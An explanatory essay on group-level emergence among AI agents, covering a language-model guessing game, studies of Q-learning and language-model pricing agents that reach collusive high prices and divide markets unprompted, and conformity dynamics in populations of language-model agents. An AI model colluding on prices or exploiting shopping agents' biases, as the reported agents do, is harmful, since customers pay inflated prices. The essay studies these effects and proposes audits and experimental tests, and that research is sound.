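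A group-level pattern can predict its own future without causing it. Suppose a server sends option A or B to each of two agents that never see each other. Each round, it picks the first agent's option at random, then sends the second agent the same option on some days and the opposite one on others. Whether the options match in one round predicts almost perfectly whether they match in the next, while neither agent's option alone predicts this at all, so Ψ is close to 1 bit. But if someone overrides one agent and breaks the match, the next round is unaffected, because the server's setting determines whether the options match. A positive Ψ therefore supports neither the difference-maker claim nor the idea that the agents affect one another.

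Hoel objects to measures like this one for a related reason. In a ring of components that each copy their neighbour, mutual information depends on how much the starting states varied, even though each component always causes the next one's state. If the record contains only one starting state, there is nothing to predict and the score is zero. Effective information avoids this because it is calculated from states set by intervention. But a researcher who estimates the transition table from logs, without intervening, has the same problem as anyone using observational data.

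### A guessing game for language models

Christoph Riedl applied these ideas to language-model agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025, since revised). In his game, each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden number. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents cannot communicate or see one another's guesses.

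Agents that all respond the same way will usually fail. Suppose the hidden number is 137 and ten agents each guess the midpoint of the range still open to them. They all say 25 (total 250), then 12 (total 120), then 18, and so on. The total is always a multiple of ten, so they get stuck between 130 and 140. They could win if seven of them said 14 and three said 13, but they would have to react differently to the same feedback.

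One agent playing alone with this method will find any number in its range, but ten copies playing together cannot reach 137. This difference is enough to support the interaction claim without a measure of synergy, and anyone who knows the method and the rules of the game can work it out in advance.

Riedl compared three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and told the agent to search by midpoints. The persona prompt added a short description of a character, such as an engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust to complement them. In the main experiment, he ran 200 groups of ten agents with each prompt, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. He chose groups of ten because that size appeared hardest. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

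Riedl recorded how far each agent's guess lay from an equal share of the hidden number and sorted these values into low and high. He applied the practical criterion and a second measure, which estimates how much of a pair's future one can predict only from both agents together. Chance and shared trends can produce apparent synergy, so he compared each result with at least 200 shuffled versions of the record. One method shuffled blocks of rounds to break the links between agents over time, and another swapped guesses between agents within a round to remove any stable roles. He also removed steady trends over time and, in a stricter check, the behaviour expected from agents that simply search by midpoints.

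The table gives p-values, except in the second row. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Test | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Pair synergy, three bins, time trends removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
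| Pair synergy, three bins, midpoint search removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| Three agents jointly predict the group's future | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The groups told to think about others show the weakest evidence of synergy on the first three rows, but the last two rows show the opposite. Riedl interprets this to mean that plain groups had plenty of synergy over time but little alignment on the goal, and swung between guessing too high and too low. Personas gave the agents stable differences. Only the third prompt produced what he calls goal-directed complementarity, in which agents keep distinct roles and also move together towards the target. In one such group, an agent chose 6 because it expected others to choose 4 or 5, and someone else to choose 7 or 8.

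Even in these groups, sets of three agents predicted little more than the best pair among them did. Riedl therefore attributes the groups' stability to alignment between pairs of agents rather than to synergy that needs three agents at once. He drew ten of 20 personas for each group, and neither the particular personas nor their variety within a group had a detectable effect on success.

The evidence for emergence is weaker than it appears from the smallest p-values. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than a well-calibrated test would produce by chance. The overall result comes from pooling many small effects, and pooling is sensitive to any flaw in the shuffled comparison. The two three-bin rows reverse depending on which baseline Riedl removed. He considers the midpoint baseline more relevant because subtracting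 it removes what the agents would do without any coordination. That is a good reason to prefer it, but a p-value of 0.025 from one of many tests is weak evidence. When he analyzed just the first ten rounds, only the third prompt met the practical criterion (p = 0.028).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups using the small Llama 3.1 8B won between 5.5% and 14% of games, depending on the prompt, and mostly overcorrected in one direction and then the other. Groups using Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 won between 51% and 75%. The larger models generally showed signs of emergence, though not on every test. Gemini and Qwen3 did best with personas alone. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, often got caught in loops when the feedback seemed inconsistent, because it could not determine whether the other agents had changed their guesses, so Riedl added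 an instruction to repeat the last guess after reconsidering more than once. The stronger models released since then may play differently.

Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, the differences between conditions are effects of the prompts. They don't show that synergy causes winning, because a prompt also changes how each agent reasons, which could affect the result independently of synergy. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success in his data, but groups high in both did better (p = 0.014). A further analysis estimated that the third prompt raised success slightly by increasing synergy (p = 0.053), assuming that nothing else affected both synergy and success. Riedl also had to correct for winning groups having less time to develop any pattern, since they stop playing once they win. The difference-maker claim therefore remains open for these groups. No result bears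 on the extra-power claim, since everything the agents did passed through their prompts and the shared feedback.

The same game would allow a more direct test of the difference-maker claim. The agents carry over only the history of guesses and feedback in their prompts, so an experimenter could stop a group midway and swap the guess histories of an agent that tends to guess high and one that tends to guess low. She could then give every agent the same history and see whether the group gets stuck. If groups kept winning after the swaps but not after the histories became identical, the division of roles would matter more than which agent held which role.

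## Collusion between pricing algorithms in simulation

Researchers have already intervened on pricing programs in simulated markets. They can train a thousand pairs of programs, force one program to cut its price, or pair a program with a rival it did not train against. The programs often end up charging high prices without being instructed to. Researchers disagree about why, partly because they use "collusion" in different senses.

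### High prices, strategies and agreements

The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) applies the term "algorithmic collusion" to prices above the Nash equilibrium of a single round. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argue that high prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs may have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. They follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices high. In a third sense, which matters most in court, collusion means an agreement. Simulated programs usually exchange nothing but prices, so the dispute about them is over the first two senses.

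### A pricing game played every week

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every week. If both choose high, each earns 10. If only one chooses low, it earns 18 and the other earns nothing. If both choose low, each earns 4. In a single week, the low price pays more whatever the rival does, so both sellers would choose it.

Repeating the game can change this. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of earning 1 next week. Suppose the rival charges the high price until someone cuts, then charges the low price for ever. A program that never cuts earns 10 a week, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. A program that cuts earns 18 once and 4 a week afterwards. Keeping the price high pays at least as well when

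10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ, so δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. The threat is credible because once one seller charges the low price, the other earns 4 by doing the same and nothing by charging more.

Suppose a program calculates the most profitable response to its rival's rule, with δ at 0.95. Keeping its price high forever is worth 200. The table shows what the program would earn by cutting its price at every opportunity instead.

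| Rival's response to a cut | Value of cutting | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | Cuts |
| Low price for one week | 224 | Cuts |
| Low price for two weeks | 178 | Keeps its price high |
| Low price for ever | 94 | Keeps its price high |

The program is the same in every row. Someone who tested it only against a rival that never punishes would see it cut its price every week. Collusion in the strategy sense is therefore a property of the pair of programs. A program can keep its rule for punishing price cuts when it moves to another market, but that rule doesn't explain why the program itself refrains from cutting, which depends on what the other program would do.

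The game supports the interaction claim but not the extra-power claim. The difference-maker is punishment that lasts at least two weeks. As in the kettle case with the two-week trial, "the pair punishes cuts" is too broad, because it also covers one week of punishment, which is not enough.

### How Q-learning programs reached high prices

The programs that Calvano and colleagues built start with no knowledge of their rivals or customers, and nobody gives them a rule for punishing. They use Q-learning, a method of trial and error that keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. Here the situation, or state s, is the pair of prices from the previous period, and the action a is the next price. With 15 possible prices, each program has 225 states and a table of 3,375 estimates. After each period, it updates only the estimate for what it just did:

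new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next state).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets. In the weekly game, suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and a program's estimate for charging the high price after a week of high prices is 150. The program charges the high price, earns 10, and returns to the same state, where its best estimate is 150. The new estimate is 0.85 × 150 + 0.15 × (10 + 0.95 × 150), or about 150.4. If this keeps happening, the estimate climbs towards 200, the true value of high prices forever.

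A program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores by picking one at random. Calvano and colleagues made these random choices steadily rarer. They ran each pair until neither program's highest-estimate price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. With settings in the middle of their range, this took 850,000 periods on average, or about 97 years at one price change an hour. But prices started to rise much earlier, and firms can train programs before using them.

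Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The gain measures the sellers' profit on a scale from 0%, what they would earn in the Nash equilibrium, to 100%, what a monopolist would earn. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the gain for two sellers ranged from 70% to 90%. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, it was 85% for two sellers, 64% for three and 56% for four.

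To test whether punishment supported these profits, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair had settled, forced one program to cut its price for one period, and then let both programs act as they had learned. When the starting price was 1.78, the rival responded by charging about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the cutter's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were mechanically returning to a resting point.

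They also report a correlation of 0.76 between the harshness of punishment and the size of the profit gain across the learning settings. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish, earned little more than competitive profits. So did programs that gave little weight to the future, with a gain of only 16% at a δ of 0.35.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of punishment. The learning settings could affect both punishment and profits, which would produce the correlation even if neither affected the other. Removing memory also shrinks the table from 3,375 estimates to 15. With the same exploration schedule, a program without memory tests each price 225 times as often in its only state, so it may price competitively because it has explored well. In another variant, where a seller entered and left the market at random, punishments were mild and price cuts were often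 profitable. The profit gain fell below 60%, which Calvano and colleagues still describe as far from competitive. This suggests that punishment was not the only thing keeping prices high.

### Programs that never learn that a cut pays

A program can keep its price high just because it has never tried cutting its price while its rival's stayed high. In the weekly game, suppose a program happens to try the low price only in weeks when its rival does too. It earns 4 each time, so it estimates the value of the low price as 4. If it then stops exploring, its estimate will never reflect the 18 it could earn by cutting alone.

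*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case that Hansen, Misra and Pai studied in 2021. Two identical programs that make no random choices explore in step, so neither ever sees what happens when only one of them cuts its price. *Artificial Intelligence* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) studies programs that buy and sell a storable good, and applies the analysis to operating batteries. The programs quickly made decisions that looked collusive, and Abada and Lambin show that imperfect exploration could be the reason. They also find that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the programs learn.

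If poor exploration explains the high prices, better programs should find the profitable price cuts. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, report simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones. They argue that progress in algorithms might sometimes solve the problem. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a class of algorithms more advanced than Q-learning can reach collusive prices much faster. In some runs, each program's strategy was also the best response to the other's, so those high prices did not come from a failure to optimise. The two findings are compatible, because they concern different algorithms and the second describes only some runs, but it would be unwise to assume that more advanced algorithms will compete harder.

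### Estimation errors that move together

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show how learning programs can cooperate without memory of what their rivals did. In their main example, two players each start with two dollars and either keep the money or put it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If g is 1.8, each player gets $3.60 when both invest and $2 when both keep their money. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping the money pays 20 cents more whatever the other player does.

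Yet Q-learning programs invested much of the time when g was high. Ignoring future rewards for simplicity, the process works like this:

- While both programs invest, each one's estimate of investing is near 3.60. Occasional experiments with keeping the money pay 3.80, so one program eventually switches.
- The other program now earns only 1.80 by investing, and it soon switches too.
- With both keeping their money, their estimates of keeping drop towards 2. They rarely try investing, so their estimates of investing stay high.
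- Both programs go back to investing, and the cycle starts again.

The programs explore independently, but each one's rewards depend on what both do, so their errors become correlated. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They derive a threshold for programs that start with the same estimates. Cooperation always breaks down when the exploration rate is above 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is 0.67 when g is 1.8 and 0.18 when g is 1.2. At lower rates, the outcome depends on the starting estimates.

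Their formula assumes that each update is vanishingly small, and *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports that it can fail at realistic learning rates. With an exploration rate of 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.05, cooperation appeared only when g was at least 1.6, although the theory predicted it from just above 1. Lowering the learning rate to 0.005 should have brought the simulations closer to the theory, but it raised the threshold to about 1.8. The mechanism may still be real, but the formula doesn't reliably predict when it will occur.

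Coupling disappears if a program updates its estimates of all actions at the same speed, for instance because someone tells it what the other choice would have earned. This is good evidence against punishment as the cause in these games, since the programs could not punish before or after the change. It also supports the interaction claim. Each program would learn the best response to an opponent with fixed behaviour, so testing the programs separately against such opponents would not predict cooperation. But the correlation between the two programs' errors is a property of the pair, so this explanation replaces one group-level cause with another.

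### A random price that keeps a rival's price high

Coupling depends on programs that estimate badly. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that high prices can also arise when both sellers do reasonably well for themselves and neither uses explicit threats. One seller first commits to a no-regret algorithm, which is guaranteed to earn, in the long run, nearly as much as any single fixed price would have. The second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against that algorithm, and may simply draw its prices at random from a fixed distribution, without reacting to anything the first seller does.

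Suppose a customer will pay up to 4 for an item that costs nothing to make, and buys from the cheaper of two sellers. The second seller charges 4 with probability 0.55 and 2 with probability 0.45. If the first seller charges 1.99, it always makes the sale and earns 1.99. If it charges 3.99, it makes the sale 55% of the time and earns 2.19 on average, so a no-regret algorithm will learn to charge 3.99. The second seller makes the other sales at 2 and earns 0.90 on average. The customer pays 3.09 on average, whereas competition would push the price towards zero.

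The theorems hold when one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the second responds in any way that earns at least as much as random pricing. They guarantee prices of only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but in the numerical results prices were at least 74% of it. For some lotteries over prices and a stricter type of no-regret algorithm, neither seller could gain by switching to another algorithm. This contradicts the common view in economics that high prices must come from threats or a failure to optimise.

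If the second seller always charged 3.98, the first seller's algorithm would learn to undercut it, and prices would fall. The first seller would undercut only to increase its profits against the prices it faced. One might still call this a kind of threat, but if every such reaction counted as punishment, ordinary competition would too.

Prices here also depend on how the other seller sets its own. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices converge to the competitive level when both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms in the simplest version of this market. A seller that charges 3.99 against the lottery could therefore end up charging almost nothing against a copy of itself.

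### Giving a program a new partner

Calvano and colleagues matched programs whose strategies had settled during training against one rival with rivals from other sessions. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. As the programs kept learning, the gain recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran similar tests with learning switched off, because firms usually train programs before using them in a market. High prices consistently broke down, and the programs behaved much as they would in a competitive market.

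Eschenbaum and colleagues compare this to overfitting, a common problem in machine learning where a system fits its training examples too closely and fails on new ones. They also found that high prices could survive a change of partner under some market conditions when each program's only input was its own last price. Such a program cannot detect a rival's price cut, so punishment could not have kept those prices high. The researchers warn that competing firms might sustain high prices by coordinating the design of their programs.

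Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the 2020 experiment with 1,024 pairs and then examined the trained programs with learning and exploration switched off. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, the original pairs averaged 0.67. Programs matched with partners from other training runs averaged 0.13, or 0.14 when the new partners came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

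After a forced price cut, prices showed the familiar fall and recovery in nearly every pair. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a program to raise its price, its rival also responded with a lower price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same price or cycle, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Trained pairs returned in 99% of trials, compared with only 70% for pairs with random tables, so the small number of possible states does not fully explain the recovery.

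The researchers also matched each trained program with a strict punisher, which charged a high price until someone cut prices and charged the competitive price from then on. Within four periods, 77% of the trained programs had cut their price. This shows that the programs had no general ability to recognise a punisher. It is weaker evidence about what kept them from cutting prices with their original partners, because a program that has stopped learning cannot find out how a new partner will respond.

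The most direct challenge to the punishment explanation is evidence that the programs could have profited by departing from their usual prices. Like Calvano and colleagues, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a one-period price cut usually lost money, as it did in 92% of their pairs. But they also calculated each program's best long-run plan against its partner's fixed rule, and found that switching to that plan would have raised the program's profits by 17.5% on average. Calvano and colleagues had concluded that there was little scope to exploit the trained programs, however smart the opponent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check considered only one change at a time from the usual prices, whereas their own plans could keep deviating. The two studies also trained their programs differently. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs by the earlier study's stopping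 rule, the average gain was 10.4%.

So the programs do not deter a seller that can plan ahead, but they still punish price cuts in a weaker sense. After a cut, the rival's price falls before prices recover, and that fall was enough to make a simple cut unprofitable. The fact that all prices lead back to one point explains the recovery but not the initial fall. The 17.5% measures a seller's gain and does not show what customers would pay, because the best plan might keep prices high much of the time.

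### Sellers that run on language models

A language model can set prices from written instructions and recent sales figures, without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) asked whether pricing agents built on these models reach high prices, whether they do so without instructions to collude, and by what mechanism. The first two questions concern collusion as high prices, and only the third concerns strategy. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues claim to be the first to study autonomous collusion by these agents experimentally. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite the work as a demonstration of price fixing.

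Language-model agents have also divided markets between them. In experiments by Lin and colleagues (2024), firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. *Institutional AI* (2026), which replicates their setting, reports that these firms came to specialise in different goods. The firms could not communicate directly, but they had a persistent memory of earlier rounds. The same paper describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. The platforms and sellers are not competitors, and the harm comes from how their strategies combine.

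Market division alone does not show that firms are punishing each other. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that spontaneous coupling can produce a similar division among advertisers bidding for keywords with simple algorithms that have no memory. To test for punishment among language-model firms, an experimenter could add a false record of a rival entering an agent's market and see whether the agent retaliates by entering the rival's market. An agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence, because they may not match what determined its choice.

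Changing partners would also be a useful test for agents that run on language models. Q-learning programs lose their high prices when paired with a new partner, because each has adapted to one rival. Two agents that run on the same language model might keep theirs, because they bring the same habits from the model's training. If they did, one could predict high prices from tests on a single agent with a few dummy rivals, and the interaction claim would be weaker than it is for Q-learning.

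### Checking one seller at a time

Regulators might be able to avoid deciding whether a group colludes. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing each seller's own data for calibrated regret, also known as swap regret. For each price a seller charged, the auditor estimates how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other price on those occasions, given what its rivals charged at the time.

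In the weekly game, a seller earns 10 when it and its rival both charge the high price. It would have earned 18 by charging the low price while its rival's price stayed high, so its regret is 8 a week and it fails the audit. When both charge the low price, each earns 4 and would have earned nothing by charging the high price, so both pass. The auditor doesn't need to see either program's code or know why the price was high.

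Arunachaleswaran and colleagues recount that if both sellers in a market have calibrated regret that shrinks towards zero, the average price must approach the competitive level. A regulator could therefore reach this conclusion about the group by checking each seller separately. But calculating a seller's regret requires the prices its rivals charged, so the check doesn't test a program in isolation.

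Every seller has to pass the audit. In the market with the lottery, the seller that learns to charge 3.99 has no regret, since 3.99 is its best price. The seller with the lottery has high regret, because whenever it charged 4 and lost the sale, it could have won the sale by charging 3.98. An auditor who checked only the first seller would certify it as non-collusive, even though customers in that market pay about three-quarters of the monopoly price.

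Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, base a stricter test on the highest regret compatible with the data. They also argue for calibrated regret over a weaker standard that compares a seller's profits only with those from a single fixed price. If a program meets only the weaker standard, a rival may be able to manipulate it into charging high prices.

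They acknowledge that a seller can pass by pretending to have higher costs. Suppose the two kettle sellers set prices in whole units and both charge 30. A seller that cut its price to 29 would make 900 a week instead of 500. If it pretends that each kettle costs it 28, its profit appears to be 100 at either price, and its regret falls to zero.

A failed audit also doesn't reveal why prices are high. Two programs that punish price cuts have the same regret, 8 a week, as two that never tried cutting prices. An auditor who knows the sellers' costs could certify that a market is competitive without first deciding whether they collude, but the audit cannot replace a group-level explanation of high prices.

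### What makes the difference to the price

Changing partners provides the best evidence for a group-level difference-maker in these simulations, because it leaves every program unchanged. The 2,048 programs in the 2026 experiment charged high prices with the partners they had trained with and nearly competitive prices with strangers. Prices depended on how well the two programs' tables fitted together. Many different pairs of tables fitted, and sharing a previous price was not enough. This supports both the interaction claim and the difference-maker claim, but the difference-maker is the fit between the tables, which may or may not involve punishment.

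Punishment cannot explain the current price once two pricing programs have stopped learning. If they have settled at 1.78, each program looks up the same entry in its table every period. An experimenter could change all their responses to a price cut to "charge 1.78", and the price would stay the same. Punishment affects the price only if something disturbs the price, or while a program is still trying out cuts and learning from the results.

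A better test would therefore take place during learning. Late in training, an experimenter could make one program in each pair ignore price cuts while the other kept exploring. In a second set of pairs, the experimenter could replace the learned punishment with a different one that took away just as much of the price-cutter's profit. If prices fell only in the first set, punishment would be what had kept them high. If prices stayed high in both, poor exploration or coupled errors would be more likely explanations.

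Whether collusion is a real cause of high prices would affect which remedies work. In the weekly game, where the programs calculate their best response, a rule against punishing rivals for cutting prices would bring prices down. The same rule would have no effect on programs that have no memory, or on a seller that draws its prices from a fixed lottery. Saying that those sellers "collude" describes their high prices but doesn't explain them.

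## Conventions and conformity in populations of language-model agents

Q-learning programs reach high prices by adapting to one partner over a long training run. Language-model agents that have never trained together can also settle on a common choice. Researchers have used two kinds of game to study how they do this. In a naming game, each agent meets one partner at a time and learns nothing about the rest of the group. In an opinion game, each agent sees what all the others have chosen.

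### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran naming games with groups of 24 agents. At each step, two randomly picked agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a group. The only history it included was the agent's own last five meetings, with both players' choices and the score.

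All the agents in a group ran on the same model. With each of four models, the groups settled on a single letter, although nobody rewarded them for agreeing as a group. Groups of up to 200 agents did too.

Agreement is not very surprising. In one two-letter version of the game, agents kept their first choice 99.4% of the time when it matched their partner's and switched 97.3% of the time when it didn't. A much simpler model of the naming game, with no language model in it, also predicts that groups will converge. More interestingly, some letters won more often than others, even when the agents had shown no preference in their first choice.

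Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked several models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every answer indicated a single opponent. An agent that believed this and permanently kept its first successful letter would hinder wider agreement, because different pairs succeed with different letters. An agent that knows the game still cannot know which of ten equivalent letters will win. The reply is convincing on that point. But an agent's habits come from its training data in any case, and the claim about interaction does not depend on their source.

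### Where the group's preference comes from

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the preference in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. They gave a single Llama 3.1 agent different memories and recorded its next choice. With an empty memory, it chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. With two meetings in memory, it mostly repeated its partner's last choice, and did so more often when that choice was M.

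| What the agent remembers | Repeats partner's last letter if it was M | Repeats it if it was Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A failure, then a match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| A match, then a failure | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

These eight memories are about equally likely early in the game, and the agent chooses M an average of 56.3% of the time across them. Its partners then meet M more often, which makes them more likely to choose it too, and the group usually settles on M.

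Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the group's bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. In their table, the bias does not show in a single agent with an empty memory, but it appears once the agent has a made-up history. This suggests that their conclusion holds for tests with an empty memory and is much weaker for tests with a made-up history.

The researchers also tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share they needed depended on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. In one case about 2% was enough, or roughly one agent in a group of 48, and in another it took 67%. Some Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on Q drifted to M without any such agents.

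### Groups that reverse their members' preference

Three of the same researchers and a fourth went on to vary the size of the group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model) and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". They compared an agent's first choice with the word that groups of 24 settled on, and found that interaction could do three things:

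- It could amplify a preference, so that groups settled on the favoured word more often than single agents chose it.
- It could create a preference among agents that had none.
- It could reverse a preference, so that groups settled on the word their members had disfavoured.

The simpler model of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, produces only amplification. The other two effects occur because a language model's preference changes with its memory. These two effects also differ between language models. Single agents running on different models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

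Larger groups were more likely to settle on their favoured word, and once they were large enough, they always did. This held for every model and word pair, apart from a few cases in which the group never agreed. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of runs at four increasing group sizes. The size needed for a certain outcome ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

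In one case, group size reversed the result. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay" in its first choice, but Llama groups of six or more favour "gay". In small groups, a word that gets ahead by luck in the first few meetings soon fills everyone's memory, so the agents' first preferences strongly influence the result. In larger groups, early luck averages out, and the result depends on how agents respond to mixed memories.

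In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Flint and colleagues also derived equations for an infinitely large group. For Llama, agreement on "straight" is unstable, meaning a small departure from it grows, while agreement on "gay" is stable.

Group size therefore affects the outcome even though every agent follows the same rule and none of them knows the group's size. But the critical size depends heavily on the model and the words, so large group size causes the outcome only in combination with particular individual dispositions.

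### A law of conformity

In the opinion game, the state of the group is part of each agent's prompt. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave every agent in a group one of two opinions. Their program then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the others' opinions under random names, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds, and the list left out its own current opinion.

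Let m be the share of agents that hold opinion A minus the share that hold B. It is 1 when everyone holds A, −1 when everyone holds B, and 0 when the group is evenly split. De Marzo and colleagues measured the probability P(m) that an agent chooses A, using nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from "cats" and "dogs" to positions on abortion. For almost all of them, the results fitted

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

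Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its bias towards A. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent chooses A 60% of the time when the group is evenly split and 3% of the time when all the others hold B.

To see where a group will settle, suppose that it is large enough for chance to average out. The agents that have just chosen are split according to P(m), so the group stops changing when their split equals the existing one, which means m = 2P(m) − 1. Substituting the formula for P(m) gives the mean-field equation,

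m = tanh(β(m + h)).

Physicists use the same equation to describe a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest and an outside field pulls them all in one direction.

### When a group stays stuck

The mean-field equation can have more than one solution, so a group whose members lean towards A may stay at B. We can work out how strong the bias must be to prevent this:

1. Draw the right-hand side as a curve and the left-hand side as a straight line of slope 1. If they cross three times, the outer two crossings are stable states, one near A and one near B. The middle crossing is a tipping point between them.
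2. A larger h shifts the curve until the stable state near B merges with the tipping point. At that moment the curve just touches the line, so its slope is also 1.
3. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²(β(m + h))). Since tanh(β(m + h)) equals m at any solution, the slope there is β(1 − m²). Setting it to 1 gives m = −√(1 − 1/β).
4. Putting this value back into the mean-field equation gives the critical bias, h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β), where artanh is the inverse of tanh.

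For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so the critical bias is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. If β is 1 or less, conformity is too weak to keep a group in a state that goes against its bias.

With β = 2 and a bias of 0.1, a group can therefore stay with 96.5% of its agents at B. If more than about 60% start at B, the group moves further towards B, and otherwise it moves to A. With a bias of 0.4, the group does not get stuck at B. Even when 96.5% hold B, an agent chooses A about 11% of the time, so support for A grows.

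Groups of language-model agents behaved much as the equation predicts. De Marzo and colleagues had groups of 50 agents, all running Gemma 3 27B, choose between the opinions "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the groups always moved to the first opinion. When 70% of agents started with the second, some groups moved to the first and others to the second. When 90% did, virtually all groups stayed with the second. When the opinions were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups running the same model always returned to renewable energy.

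The researchers also tested 20 random opinion pairs on each of the nine models, running each pair ten times with groups that started far from their bias. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered. More than 60% of all pairs fell inside the trap for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Rewording the prompt could move some pairs across the boundary.

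De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state "collective misalignment", meaning that the group has departed from the choice it would make if it started evenly split. A group stuck on tea when its members lean towards coffee would qualify, so the percentages do not measure how often groups adopt harmful views.

### Same members, opposite opinions

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a group's history matters by adding stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. In one run, 35 of them joined 50 ordinary Gemma agents and could influence them only by appearing on the list as supporters of biological sex classification. The ordinary agents switched to that opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents left. In the energy case, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

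The researchers then changed the number of stubborn agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back again. The group showed what physicists call hysteresis. At the same step, with the same ordinary agents and the same number of stubborn ones, it could hold either opinion, depending on which side the stubborn agents had previously taken.

The theory also predicts how many stubborn agents are needed to switch a group from one option to the other. With 50 ordinary agents, β = 2 and h = 0.1, it takes 15 stubborn agents committed to B to move the group from A to B, but only 6 committed to A to move it back, because the bias favors A.

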